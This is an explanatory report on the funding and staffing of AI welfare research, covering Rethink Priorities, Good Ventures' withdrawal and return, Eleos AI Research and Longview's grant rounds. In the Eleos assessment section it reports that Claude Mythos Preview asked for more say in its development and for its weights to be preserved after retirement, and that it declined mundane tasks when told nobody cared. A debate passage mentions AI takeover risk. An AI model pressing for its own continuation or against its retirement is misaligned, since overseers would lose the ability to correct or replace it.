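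Commissions also protect salaries better than they protect a research agenda. The global health department, which had the longest runway in the table, relied mainly on clients in 2025. It completed 12 commissioned projects, and demand was high enough for it to hire three more researchers. Yet its staff spent only 5% to 10% of their time on research they had chosen themselves, which Davis and colleagues listed as one of the year's problems. An AI welfare team with enough paying clients might have the same problem. It would also need clients interested in AI welfare, and the most obvious ones are AI companies.

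For someone with broad interests, the best protection against a grant ending is the chance to change subject. In a 2026 advert for a cause-prioritization researcher in Worldview Investigations, Rethink Priorities expected the person to help with other projects as needed, such as the AI Cognition Initiative. The survey department also wanted $50,000 to $200,000 for studies of how to understand and communicate about digital minds, so the AI welfare team isn't the only place in the organization to work on the subject. If a grant ends, a philosopher who can also compare charities, or a statistician who can analyze a survey, can move to other work without applying for a new job.

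That flexibility can also take people away from AI welfare. The Interdisciplinary Research Hub, which works across departments, was due to draw on existing staff instead of new hires, and one of its first tasks was to prepare advice on a possible wave of new donations. The versatility that makes a researcher easy to keep employed also makes them easy to reassign. The risk is greatest for someone building a reputation in AI welfare, because a year spent on other subjects leaves a gap in their AI welfare publications while the field is taking shape. Someone who wants a stable research job on any subject loses much less.

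The departments' separate balances limit the protection further. In September 2025 the global health team held more than a year's spending, but donors had given that money for global health, so it couldn't pay an AI welfare researcher unless the work fell within the terms of the gift. These restrictions can be hard to see in financial reports. Rethink Priorities' accounts counted $12.4 million as available for general spending within a year. That figure excludes money for sponsored projects but includes money restricted to the organization's own departments, because those departments are part of its normal activities. A grant for fish welfare would therefore count as available, even though it couldn't pay staff in every department.

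Managers can choose how to spend unrestricted funds, but they may consider what the donors of those funds would like. For 2026, Rethink Priorities planned to spend no unrestricted money on projects that deal only with invertebrates, partly because several important unrestricted donors preferred other uses. Invertebrate welfare is one of the subjects the organization became known for, so even a team central to its reputation may have to rely on its own grants.

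A larger organization doesn't necessarily have many independent sources of money. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Rethink Priorities* show that 22 grantmakers gave the organization $42.5 million between 2020 and 2024. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave 49% of it, Good Ventures 16%, the National Philanthropic Trust 12% and Effective Ventures Foundation USA 11%. The concentration index is about 0.3, roughly what three equal funders would produce. The real figure is uncertain because the Silicon Valley foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust pass on money from other donors. It would be about 0.46 if the Silicon Valley foundation's grants followed the same advice as Good Ventures' grants, and below 0.3 if they came from many unconnected people. The filings cover the whole organization, including sponsored projects, and the AI welfare team may depend on fewer funders.

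There is no public record of layoffs from the team in 2025 or 2026. That is mildly reassuring, but employers don't have to announce that they let a contract end or didn't replace someone who left. The team's steady balance during 2025 and its two vacancies in 2026 are better evidence that it wasn't shrinking. Most of its money had been given for particular work, and it had enough to fund its researchers for less than seven months.

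## Good Ventures' withdrawal from digital minds funding and its return

Rethink Priorities' AI welfare team lost money it had expected in 2024 because Good Ventures changed its plans. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, supplied most of the money that Open Philanthropy directed to grantees and was by far the largest donor in the effective altruism movement. In June 2024, it left several areas and decided not to fund digital minds. About 15 months later, on October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, announced that Good Ventures was open to such grants again. Without income, the reserves the Rethink Priorities team held in September 2025 would have lasted less than half as long as that pause.

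### The decision of June 2024

Good Ventures planned to keep increasing its giving overall but to leave "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. By default, it would also stop entering new causes in the near term. It apologized to the affected grantees and told them the decision didn't reflect the value of their work.

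The announcement didn't list the areas. People who worked in them pieced together a list that included wild animals, farmed shrimp and other invertebrates, and digital minds. The only area Berger named was digital minds. He said his staff had hoped to explore it, and he asked other interested donors to get in touch.

Strictly speaking, Good Ventures declined to enter the field. But Open Philanthropy had already recommended at least two grants for research on AI consciousness and moral status. One was for $210,552 to the Université de Montréal, according to Longterm Wiki's *Université de Montréal*, and the other was for $237,931 to Mila, an AI institute in the same city, according to Longterm Wiki's *Mila*. The money paid for postdoctoral researchers, students, publications and workshops. Open Philanthropy classed the Montréal grant as work on the risks of advanced AI, so research on AI consciousness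 could get funding without having its own program. The 2024 decision presumably ended that kind of funding too.

For most of its first decade, Open Philanthropy struggled to find enough good projects to meet Good Ventures' spending targets, which gave its staff a reason to explore new subjects. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, described a major change of direction as Good Ventures approached its founders' intended level of spending. The timing was unlucky for a new field, because Open Philanthropy now had to be choosier with Good Ventures' money and look for other donors.

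### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz explained the decision in a long public discussion with people it affected. He wrote that the main constraint was his energy and attention, not money. Every area Good Ventures funded took some of his energy, and he found it harder to spend on areas he wasn't convinced about. While the foundation was expanding, he had treated its capital as almost unlimited and assumed everything else was too. He said AI safety now took up all his attention.

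He also wrote that digital minds research might have the side effect of leading people to think that concern about AI safety depends on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He later retracted the comment because he felt readers had misunderstood it. He said that he hadn't meant to argue against the research and that he considered digital minds to be within the circle of moral concern. He also thought "PR risk" was too narrow a name for the problem, which included stress and the loss of political influence.

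Moskovitz had once suggested funding an independent endowment that would choose its own grants, but his team told him that critics would still hold Good Ventures responsible. As an example, he said many people in San Francisco disliked the foundation because they thought it had supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. The foundation's grant was made in 2019, for unrelated work, to a group that backed Boudin in later years, and Moskovitz himself hadn't voted for Boudin.

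Moskovitz wrote of the cuts in general that the foundation had first tried to deal with problem grants one at a time. That failed because he couldn't tell, when approving grants, which ones he would later regret. He chose to drop whole areas, knowing that he would miss some good projects. For applicants in controversial fields, this means that even an excellent proposal can't overcome a funder's decision to drop the whole area.

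Finally, he wanted other donors to share the responsibility. The rise of FTX, whose founder gave heavily to similar causes, had led him to expect more large donors, but he no longer did after FTX collapsed. He thought digital minds research was still cheap, and he hoped a donor would both fund it and help explain it to the public.

### The critics' replies

The most persistent critic was Oliver Habryka, who ran Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the discussion site LessWrong. Lightcone had lost support in the same round of cuts, so he had a stake in the argument. Habryka doubted that digital minds research would embarrass anyone. He wrote that a movement had "pretty seriously lost its path" if it didn't ask whether the minds it hoped to control had moral value. He argued that the answer could also affect technical choices in AI safety, particularly about how to control AI systems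 that might resist.

Habryka also thought the cuts would drive other donors away. He believed that people such as the investor Jaan Tallinn had joined the movement partly because it was willing to study strange questions. Moskovitz found this hard to believe and thought a different approach could have attracted many more donors. Neither of them offered conclusive evidence for his view.

There was also little evidence about public reaction. One participant observed that most of the movement's bad press over the previous year had concerned areas that Good Ventures was continuing to fund. Another said that even highly educated friends found it odd to spend money on the welfare of future AI systems, and thought a hostile article would be easy to write. Both points can be true, since a subject with little funding would also have received little coverage.

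Another objection was that if digital minds research could damage AI safety, as Moskovitz feared, it could do so whoever paid for it, and other donors might take less care over how the work looked to outsiders. Moskovitz replied that spreading grants among several funders reduced some of the risks some of the time. It would certainly reduce the demands on his own attention, even if it did not protect the reputation of AI safety.

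Some participants disagreed about whether the research was urgent. Ozzie Gooen, who stressed that he wasn't an expert, argued that most of it could wait until after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. He expected little or no AI suffering before then, and much better tools for answering the questions afterward. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought there was about a 75% chance that Gooen was right about the period before AGI, but he wasn't very reassured, because there might already be vast numbers of digital minds two years after AGI. He also thought people might be able to reduce the danger of an AI takeover by making deals with AI systems, which would require knowing what those systems prefer, if anything. A 15-month gap in funding does little harm if Gooen is right about the timing, but it could matter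 a good deal if Greenblatt is right.

### How long the replacement money lasted

A few months after the withdrawal, a Rethink Priorities representative wrote that it had probably cost the organization "significant funding for digital sentience", but called this estimate speculative. This caution was sensible because Good Ventures hadn't committed to entering the field, so nobody could know which proposals it would have approved. Rethink Priorities had raised some replacement funding but had no long-term commitments.

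Rethink Priorities' work on insects fared better than its work on digital minds. Good Ventures had supported much of its research on invertebrates and wild animals over the previous 18 months, and after Good Ventures withdrew, The Navigation Fund promised to sustain the insect portfolio through 2026. Another donor could see exactly what the insect team had lost and how much it would cost to replace. This was harder to show for the digital minds researchers, who had mostly lost the prospect of funding.

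The Shrimp Welfare Project, which persuades retailers and farms to stun shrimp before slaughter, is a clearer example of dependence on one donor. Open Philanthropy had provided 80% to 90% of its funding through a grant due to end in December 2025. The Navigation Fund agreed to fill the gap until at least the end of 2026. From the announcement, the project had about 18 months left on its old grant and another 12 months of funding from the new funder, and an organization with that much notice can survive losing nearly all its income.

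The project's income remained nearly as concentrated after the replacement. A funder with an 80% share adds 0.64 to the concentration index, and one with a 90% share adds 0.81. If The Navigation Fund took over Open Philanthropy's exact share, the index stayed the same. *Shrimp Welfare Project*, a profile by the charity reviewer Animal Charity Evaluators, lists revenue of $2.9 million for 2024 and estimates that the project could make good use of $3.6 million a year in 2026 and 2027. No donor has publicly promised to cover the $3.6 million.

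The same kind of help covered less time for larger organizations. Wild Animal Initiative, which studies the welfare of animals in nature, spent about $4 million a year. According to *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, The Navigation Fund pledged it $1 million. That would last three months at its existing budget, or five months if it cut the budget by 40%. The fund planned no more grants for wild animal welfare until at least 2027. The subject hadn't been one of its priorities before Open Philanthropy left.

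| Work that lost support | Replacement funding | Time it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Shrimp Welfare Project | The Navigation Fund filled the gap | About 12 months |
| Wild Animal Initiative | $1 million from The Navigation Fund | 3 to 5 months |
| New York University's Wild Animal Welfare Program | The Navigation Fund | About 18 months |
| Insect research at Rethink Priorities | The Navigation Fund | Through 2026 |
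| Digital sentience research at Rethink Priorities | Some money raised, donors not named | No long-term commitments |

Good Ventures had hoped that other donors would take over and that the areas it left would eventually have a wider range of funders. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a public question posted some months later, quotes that hope and asks for examples. Its author knew about Wild Animal Initiative but had heard from few others. In the animal cases in the table, one new funder replaced one old one.

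### From The Navigation Fund to Astera

The Navigation Fund also entered digital minds funding as a partner in Longview's call, which *Digital Sentience Funding Opportunities* announced in May 2025. Researchers studying shrimp, insects, wild animals and AI sentience therefore all relied to some extent on the same fund.

The Navigation Fund has since transferred its part in that work to the Astera Institute "to continue its development", according to Longview's note to Longview Philanthropy's *Career Transition Fellowships on Digital Sentience*. Astera makes grants and runs its own research. The technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, who co-founded Astera, is also the donor behind The Navigation Fund, so the transfer probably changed who makes the decisions but not the source of the money.

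Astera then changed its own plans, announcing on February 23 that it would concentrate on two areas, AI-enabled life sciences and "intelligence—both biological and artificial" (McCaleb and Chou, 2026, *Sharpening Astera's focus*). Each division would run much like a start-up, under a leader with wide authority. The institute would also refocus its residency program on people and ideas that matched its long-term commitments and in-house expertise.

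McCaleb and Chou didn't mention digital sentience, so their announcement doesn't show whether the grants ended. The subject could still fit, since one of the two areas covers artificial intelligence. Astera also plans to spend more than $600 million over a decade on neuroscience, including how the brain produces conscious experience, according to *Digital Minds in 2025*. But that program studies brains, so a philosopher studying what companies owe their AI systems has little to offer it. A preference for in-house expertise also favors Astera's own staff over small outside nonprofits.

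No new Astera grant or funding call for digital sentience is publicly known, nor is any decision to stop. Fellows who started with The Navigation Fund's support may have trouble renewing it, because the people who approved the first grant may no longer decide on the next one, and the new decision-makers may not have chosen the subject themselves.

### What Good Ventures has funded since its return

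Berger's short announcement in October 2025 didn't explain why Good Ventures had changed its mind. Open Philanthropy hadn't decided which team would handle digital minds grants or whether to invite public applications. Berger said the change wasn't a "huge update", because Open Philanthropy was working with more donors and expected to find money for the best projects whether or not Good Ventures wanted to fund them.

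Good Ventures has made no publicly known digital minds grant since then. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, posts regular updates, and those up to autumn 2026 include a $7 million call for more humane ways to slaughter fish, a $10 million to $30 million call on global health in an age of powerful AI, and a search for founders of ambitious AI safety projects. None of the calls listed is for digital minds. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger reported that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, the most in its history, but didn't mention digital minds.

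Good Ventures may have funded some work that isn't public, since Coefficient Giving doesn't publish every grant. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of who funds AI safety, counts about $400 million in public grants from Coefficient Giving for 2025 and gives no estimate for the unpublished ones. A researcher could also have received money through Coefficient Giving's general fellowships or its support for career changes. Still, a nonprofit can't budget for grants it has only been told are possible. More than a year after the announcement, applicants have no published budget for digital minds and no deadline.

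Coefficient Giving's other donors may matter more. They provided over $200 million in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before and roughly a fifth of the total. If some of them care about AI welfare, a grantee could receive money through Coefficient Giving even if Good Ventures withdrew again, though the funding would still depend on Coefficient Giving's opinion of the grantee's work.

Researchers can apply to more funders outside Coefficient Giving than they could in 2024. Longview has a Digital Minds Fund and held a second funding round in 2026. Macroscopic Ventures, whose aims include AI welfare, plans to donate $100 million across all its causes in 2026, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes a new fund that is open to digital sentience but expects it to be among a small minority of grants. It isn't clear from these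 sources how much money will reach AI welfare researchers.

More donors may not mean quicker decisions. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. Most of that money can't be granted until a tiny number of advisers find and check projects. Digital minds proposals have to compete for those advisers' time, much as they once competed for Moskovitz's.

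### Whether more funders make a job safer

Moskovitz, Berger and Habryka all believed that too many organizations relied on Good Ventures. Berger expected a wider range of donors to make funding more stable, because grantees would lose less when one donor left, and Good Ventures would have less reason to leave if other donors shared more of the burden.

Research on nonprofit finance supports a weaker version of this advice. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Nonprofit Financial Health* (Hung and Hager, 2019) combined 296 results from 40 studies and found a small positive association between varied income and financial health. However, *Building Nonprofit Financial Capacity* (Chikoto and Neely, 2014) found that nonprofits with concentrated income increased their revenue more over time.

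These findings apply only loosely to AI welfare groups. Such studies often measure the mix of income types rather than the number of donors. For example, Carroll and Stater's *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations* (2009) found steadier revenue among nonprofits that relied evenly on donations, earned income and investments. On that measure, a research group funded by ten independent foundations would still count as concentrated, because all its money comes from donations. The results are also associations, and income diversity may partly result from an organization's health, since healthy organizations may find it easier to attract new kinds of income.

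A simple calculation shows what extra donors can and can't do. Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, and an invented nonprofit employs four researchers. With a single funder, there is a 20% chance that all four jobs lose their funding. Now suppose four independent funders each pay for one job. For $n$ funders that each leave with probability $p$, the chances are

$$P(\text{all leave}) = p^n \qquad P(\text{at least one leaves}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

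With four funders, the chance of losing all funding falls to 0.16%, but the chance of losing the funding for at least one job rises to 59%. Each researcher still has a 20% chance of losing the grant that pays their salary. However, the organization will almost certainly survive, so it may be able to pay that person from its reserves while it looks for a new funder. Restricted grants make this harder.

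If all four funders follow the same adviser and would leave together, the nonprofit's chance of losing all its funding goes back to 20%, and it still has to write four sets of applications and reports.

That extra work can be a serious burden for a group as small as Sentience Institute. Gooen pointed out that growing companies sometimes spend 20% to 60% of their budgets on sales and marketing, whereas a nonprofit in the movement typically gets a $200,000 grant for work that costs about $200,000. Such a grant leaves no money to look for a second donor.

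## Eleos AI: a young organization devoted to AI welfare

Eleos AI Research is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works only on AI welfare. It raised $762,250 in 2024, its first year, and recorded no fundraising costs. By June 2026 it was offering research scientists up to $428,982 a year, more than three times the top salary for Rethink Priorities' AI welfare researchers.

### Founders and staff

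Eleos has had tax-exempt status since July 2024, according to Holdings' *Eleos Ai Research Inc*, an online profile of the charity. It also used the name Frontier Ethics Research Institute, which appears in the policies attached to its 2024 tax return. Siviq's copy of the return lists Kyle Fish as president, working about 10 hours a week, Robert Long as vice president, and Luisa Rodriguez as a board member. Transformer's *It's time to take AI welfare seriously* reported that Anthropic hired Fish in 2024 as its first full-time AI welfare researcher. Long signed the return as president in November 2025.

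The return shows no pay for any of the three. It lists $224,897 in wages, without naming the recipients, and zero employees. Payroll taxes came to about 8% of the wages, which suggests that Eleos did have staff. The zero is probably a mistake or the result of another firm running the payroll.

Eleos had three people when Rodriguez interviewed Long for 80,000 Hours in November 2025. Built In's *Eleos AI Research*, a job-board profile, listed four employees in June 2026. Five people are named in connection with Eleos in 2025 and 2026: Long; managing director Rosie Campbell, who previously worked on policy at OpenAI; chief scientist Dillon Plunkett, a cognitive neuroscientist and former Anthropic Fellow; senior research lead Patrick Butlin, a philosopher who used to work at two research institutes in Oxford (MATS's *Patrick Butlin*); and Larissa Schiavo, who represented Eleos on Bloomberg's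 *Odd Lots* podcast (Reletter's *Eleos’s Substack*). Four or five is a fair estimate for mid-2026, before any summer hires started.

Most of these people have senior titles, so a new scientist would work with the people who set the research agenda but have few colleagues at the same level. The scientist's main supervisor might also be far away. Plunkett leads the experimental research and mentors fellows in Boston, according to MATS's *Dillon Plunkett*, while Eleos wants its new scientists in the Berkeley office.

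### Research and advice

Eleos became known for *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report written with New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy. The report, coauthored by the philosopher David Chalmers, argues that there is a non-negligible chance that some AI systems will soon matter morally for their own sake. It treats a realistic chance as enough to require preparation, so its argument doesn't depend on showing that any current system is conscious. Anthropic cited the report in *Exploring model welfare*, which announced the company's own research program.

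Eleos has since done more experiments. Its *Research priorities for AI welfare* described the best existing methods of assessing AI systems for consciousness as too laborious for companies to use, and called for standard tests instead, starting with whether a model's preferences are consistent. The MATS page *Dillon Plunkett (Eleos AI Research)* lists related questions for visiting fellows, such as when a model's stated preferences differ from its choices, and whether its answers about itself change after long reasoning or a long conversation.

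Eleos also studies practical steps companies could take for AI systems, such as letting a model leave a distressing conversation. It judges such measures by whether they would help a system that does have welfare, whether the evidence holds up under several theories, and whether they could backfire. It prefers measures that also make AI safer, since those would be worth having even if current systems turn out to have no welfare.

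Eleos also holds a conference on AI consciousness and welfare, publishes an occasional newsletter and supervises fellows. This is a lot of work for four or five people. In early 2026 Campbell was looking for fellows to help with basic tasks such as improving the website and setting up a contacts database. The head of operations post advertised later that year would take over some of this work from the researchers.

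### The vacancies of 2026

Eleos AI Research advertised a job for a research scientist, with a salary of $201,634 to $428,982 depending on seniority, and asked for applications by June 21, 2026. The scientist would study whether language models can examine their own states, what they prefer, and how they represent good and bad experiences internally. Eleos also expects the scientist to assess the newest models, write papers and give talks.

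Applicants need a record of leading and publishing machine learning research, and the engineering skill to build their own experimental tools. The advert also lists a PhD in computer science or the cognitive sciences and experience with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behavior. A philosopher without a technical record would have little chance at this post. Sentience Institute recruited from a much broader group, because its applicants could qualify with expertise in surveys or interviews.

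Eleos pays all of an employee's health, dental and vision premiums and 75% of dependents' premiums. It matches retirement contributions up to 6% of salary, twice the limit at Rethink Priorities. Staff get unlimited paid time off, parental leave, catered meals and a relocation stipend. They have to come to the Berkeley office at least three days a week, though Eleos might later hire scientists elsewhere. It may be able to sponsor a visa, depending on the applicant's situation.

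The head of operations post paid $183,696, which is unusually high for nonprofit work on AI welfare and well above the top of Rethink Priorities' range for its researchers in the subject. Eleos AI Research's *Head of Operations* called for several years of experience, a record of handling budgets, filings and contracts with very few errors, and readiness to build and manage a team as the organization grows. The prospect of managing a team gives the post more room for promotion than most jobs at a group this size.

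OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, look for the same technical skills as Eleos. OpenAI lists pay of $250,000 to $445,000 plus equity for a *Research Scientist*. An older METR advert gives a salary range that overlaps with most of Eleos's.

| Employer | Research salary | Notes |
|---|---:|---|
| Sentience Institute | $50,000–$65,000 | 2023, remote |
| Rethink Priorities | $75,900–$125,400 | 2026, remote |
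| METR | $158,000–$365,000 | Older advert, Berkeley |
| Eleos | $201,634–$428,982 | 2026, Berkeley |
| OpenAI | $250,000–$445,000 | Equity and possible bonuses on top |

Eleos is evidently recruiting from the same people as AI companies. Its salary range is only about 4% below OpenAI's at the top and 19% below at the bottom. But Eleos has no shares to offer, and equity at a leading AI company may be worth more than the difference in salary. A scientist who chooses Eleos over OpenAI could therefore give up a good deal of money, though their salary wouldn't be far below the going rate in an expensive area.

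Rethink Priorities wanted similar skills for its technical post but offered less than half the salary. Its researcher can live somewhere cheaper, and the post is open to people with less experience than Eleos seems to want. Even so, a mid-range scientist at Eleos earns about three times as much as a mid-range researcher at Rethink Priorities. Donors who care only about the amount of research might prefer three people to one. Eleos's decision to pay more is easier to defend if very few people can do the work, and Long has found such people hard to hire.

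### What one scientist costs

A donor has to cover more than the salary. If $S$ is the salary, $b$ the rate for payroll taxes and benefits, and $o$ the rate for overhead, the yearly cost is

$$\text{cost} = S(1+b)(1+o)$$

The table uses assumed rates of 20% for taxes and benefits and 30% for overhead, because Eleos hasn't published either in its adverts. Overhead covers the office, travel, accounting and management. The table leaves out the cost of computing for large experiments.

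| | Bottom of range | Middle | Top of range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Salary | $202,000 | $315,000 | $429,000 |
| Taxes and benefits (20%) | $40,000 | $63,000 | $86,000 |
| Overhead (30%) | $73,000 | $114,000 | $154,000 |
| Grant income needed each year | $315,000 | $492,000 | $669,000 |

Eleos's least expensive scientist would cost more a year than the organization's total spending in 2024. The most expensive would cost 88% of what it raised that year. The $130,000 that Rethink Priorities requested for work on digital consciousness would pay for Eleos's least expensive scientist for five months.

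The overhead rate is probably too low for an organization this small. Two mid-range scientists would bring in about $227,000 a year for overhead, but the head of operations would cost about $220,000 with taxes and benefits, leaving almost nothing for the office or travel. At a 50% rate, roughly what Rethink Priorities' departments need for core operations, one scientist would require $363,000 to $772,000 a year.

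High pay makes a lost grant harder to replace, which matters to anyone considering the job. A $100,000 gift could fund a Sentience Institute researcher for a year or more, but a mid-range Eleos scientist for less than three months. Eleos could offer a lower salary instead of ending the job, but someone who could work at OpenAI might not accept it.

### Income, reserves and donors

Eleos's 2024 return is the only one with public figures, and it predates the assessments of Anthropic's models and the 2026 vacancies. Eleos spent $299,995 that year, 84% of it on staff. The rest included about $11,000 for coworking space and $6,700 for travel. At the end of the year it had $462,636 in cash and no investments, so unlike Sentience Institute, it had little exposure to the stock market.

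Without more income, Eleos's 2024 reserves would have lasted 18.5 months if that year's spending had been spread over 12 months. But Eleos became tax-exempt only in July. If nearly all the spending fell in the second half of the year, the reserves would have lasted about nine months, until October 2025. Eleos was still hiring in June 2026, at salaries those reserves couldn't have supported for long, so it had almost certainly raised a good deal more. It isn't clear how much it raised or how many years the funding covers. The research scientist advert mentions neither an end date nor a grant for the post.

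Eleos signed its 2024 return in mid-November 2025. If it kept to the same timetable for 2025, it would not have filed that return until November 2026, and filings often take longer to appear in public databases. For now, applicants have to ask Eleos about its current reserves.

The public copy of the return withholds donors' names and the size of each gift, so outsiders can't use it to calculate the largest funder's share or the concentration index. Contributions came to exactly $762,000, which looks more like a few large grants in round sums than many small donations, though the money could have come from one donor or ten.

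The public support test doesn't help identify how much Eleos relied on large donors, though it gave a rough clue for Sentience Institute. Eleos's return counts the $762,000 twice, for a total of $1,524,000, and reports all of it as public support. It was also the organization's first return, so there were no earlier years to compare.

Other public pages add little about Eleos's funding. *Eleos AI Research Inc*, a donation page, shows a few individual supporters. *Eleos AI Research*, a profile on the charitable funding site Manifund, shows a balance of $0, but grants could have already passed through the account. Some nonprofits publish much more. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more with its donor and date. That much detail would be enough to work out how concentrated the funding of a group like Eleos is.

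Eleos reported no revenue from services in its return for 2024, so it apparently relied on donations and wasn't selling research or advice to AI companies that year. It had already begun to advise them, though, and the activities listed in the return include working with leading AI companies and policymakers to get AI welfare taken into account.

### Assessing Anthropic's models

Eleos first assessed a Claude model in 2025. Anthropic included an external welfare evaluation in Claude 4's system card, the document in which a company reports how it tested a model. Before the release, Eleos asked Claude how it felt about being deployed and what it preferred, and ran some experiments on its preferences. Long told Rodriguez that Claude tended to describe loneliness between conversations and distress at losing its memories. He took the reports seriously but doubted them, partly because Claude has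 no way of noticing the time between conversations. Announcing a July roundtable on the assessments, NYU (2025) wrote that Eleos and Anthropic had both emphasized in documenting their findings that such evidence shouldn't be taken at face value.

In 2026 Eleos carried out a larger assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers conducted 259 manual interviews with two snapshots, or unfinished versions, of the model and ran automated tests of its behavior. The model often used the language of feelings but usually qualified it, for example by describing "something that functions like" an emotion. When pressed on whether it was conscious, it usually gave a qualified yes. It was much less suggestible on these subjects than Claude Opus 4, which Eleos had assessed a year earlier.

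The automated tests were designed to check the model's statements against its behavior. Mythos Preview gave fairly consistent answers about which tasks it preferred, but among harmless tasks these answers only weakly predicted its choices. It tended to report liking creative and complex tasks but didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones, a mismatch that an interview alone would have missed.

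Eleos also looked for tasks that the model does reluctantly. One snapshot had named corporate "positivity-speak", the upbeat language of some company messages, as something it disliked. When Eleos told the model to write such text, it did so without protest. When Eleos told it that the user didn't care whether the work got done, it declined many of these tasks but still did other mundane ones. Training a model to follow instructions may mask a preference until the model has an easy way to refuse, so the second version of the test is more informative, though it doesn't show that the model feels anything when it writes the text.

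The most serious objection to the interviews is that a company trains its model in how to talk about itself. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle*, a skeptical essay on the EA Forum, compares the exercise to a pastry chef asking a croissant whether it is flaky. Eleos's own results give the objection some support, since the model's statements closely matched what is said about Claude's nature in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants the model to have. When a model repeats what it learned in training, its answers are weak evidence about its inner states. The gap between its answers and its choices is harder to explain this way, so the behavioral tests are the more valuable part of the work.

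A second outside assessor of the same model, a psychiatrist who spent about 20 hours with an early snapshot, identified aloneness and discontinuity among its core concerns and anxiety as one of its main emotional states. Eleos, by contrast, found equanimity about the model's short-lived existence and lack of autonomy. Both findings may be accurate, since the versions and methods differed. But a company that relied on only one assessor could get a much more comforting or more worrying account than the other would give.

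### Independence from AI companies

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes Eleos's assessment as independent and includes a summary written by Eleos, but it doesn't state whether Anthropic paid for the work. Eleos's assessments came after the period covered by its 2024 return, so the absence of service income in that return isn't evidence that Eleos worked for free in 2026.

The system card also gives only partial information about Eleos's access to the model. Eleos had two snapshots before release, and its summary describes interviews and behavioral tests. Anthropic's staff could also measure the model's internal activity. In one of their examples, activity associated with desperation rose as the model repeatedly failed to prove an impossible inequality. Eleos's summary doesn't indicate that Eleos checked measurements of this kind. Outside researchers who can see only a model's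 answers have to trust the company's account of its internal activity.

The summary doesn't give the terms of publication, such as whether Anthropic could ask for changes or delay a report. It does include findings a company might have preferred to leave out. Mythos Preview expressed a wish for more say in its development, the ability to leave some interactions, and the preservation of its weights (the numbers that make up the model) after retirement. But publishing these wishes did Anthropic little harm, because none of them obliged it to postpone the release. Publishing a finding that called for an expensive change or a delay would be a better test of independence.

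Eleos and Anthropic also have close personal ties. The speakers announced for the NYU roundtable were Fish for Anthropic and Long and Campbell for Eleos. Fish had been president of Eleos the year before. When Anthropic announced its welfare program, Eleos congratulated both the company and Fish in its newsletter. In such a small field, it would be hard to find an expert assessor without friends at the company, but friendships can make it awkward to publish a harsh report, even when nobody applies pressure.

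Eleos reported on its 2024 return that it had no written conflict of interest policy. This may be another mistake, because text attached to the same return lists such a policy among the documents that the organization must show the public. Eleos might also have written the policy after the return was prepared. Applicants would learn more from the current policy, including whether it covers staff who are discussing jobs with a company they assess.

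Working closely with AI companies is part of Eleos's strategy. According to Eleos, a working group on digital minds at Constellation, a research center in the Bay Area, helped shape many of the early welfare measures at companies such as Anthropic. Eleos wants to restart the group and expand its work with leading AI companies by building relationships and "finding opportunities to provide value". Outsiders can't easily verify how much the group influenced Anthropic. Still, the case for access is plausible, because a critic without it can't interview a model before release, and a company is more likely to act on advice from people it trusts.

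The same strategy could make Eleos reluctant to recommend unpopular measures. Eleos prefers measures that also help safety, which gives companies another reason to adopt them, but the measures that matter most for AI systems might be the ones that don't benefit the company. Eleos partly anticipates this in its research priorities, where it warns against using current political feasibility as the only filter and reports that it hasn't dropped many projects on the grounds that companies might do them anyway. In the same document, Eleos describes credibility as a matter of rigor and careful communication, but doesn't discuss how access or the prospect of a company job might affect its judgment.

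High salaries may reduce the pressure on researchers to please possible future employers. A researcher earning $60,000 has a strong financial reason to stay on good terms with a company that could pay several times as much, while a scientist earning $350,000 has less to gain by moving, apart from equity. But high salaries also make losing a donor more damaging, so if a company or its staff ever became a major source of Eleos's income, Eleos could come under similar pressure to please that company.

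Access to models can be as concentrated as funding. Eleos's detailed assessments of Claude 4 and Mythos Preview depended on the cooperation of one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped cooperating, Eleos's scientists could still study public models, including the internals of those with downloadable weights. But they would lose the early access that lets them assess models before release, and a scientist hired partly to do those assessments would need a different research plan.

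## Longview Philanthropy's grant and fellowship rounds of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, eleven months after Good Ventures withdrew from digital minds, Longview Philanthropy opened a funding call for the subject. *Digital Minds in 2025* calls it the first large call specifically for digital minds. Longview ran it as the Digital Sentience Consortium with The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit that makes grants and investments. Longview announced a second round in 2026 without naming other funders, and closed it on July 24. The two rounds covered most kinds of job in the field, from a few months of retraining to founding a new organization.

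Zach Freitas-Groff, who manages Longview's fund for digital minds, announced both rounds. He is an economist with no background in philosophy or computer science, and he wrote in 2025 that there was no particular reason he should be one of the few grantmakers on the subject. He described the first round as "hits-based", which means trying many approaches in the hope that a few succeed well enough to justify the rest. He expected the strategy might change in many directions. A grantee in such a program can do competent work and still not get a second grant, because the funder plans from the start to drop some approaches.

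### What the rounds offered

Both rounds had three tracks. Project grants, which Longview calls grants for applied work, pay for organizations, programs and events. Research fellowships pay established or recently qualified researchers. Career transition fellowships, which Longview renamed "career development" fellowships in 2026, support people moving into the field. Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* gives the 2025 terms for researchers.

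| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | July 9 | July 24, extended from July 10 |
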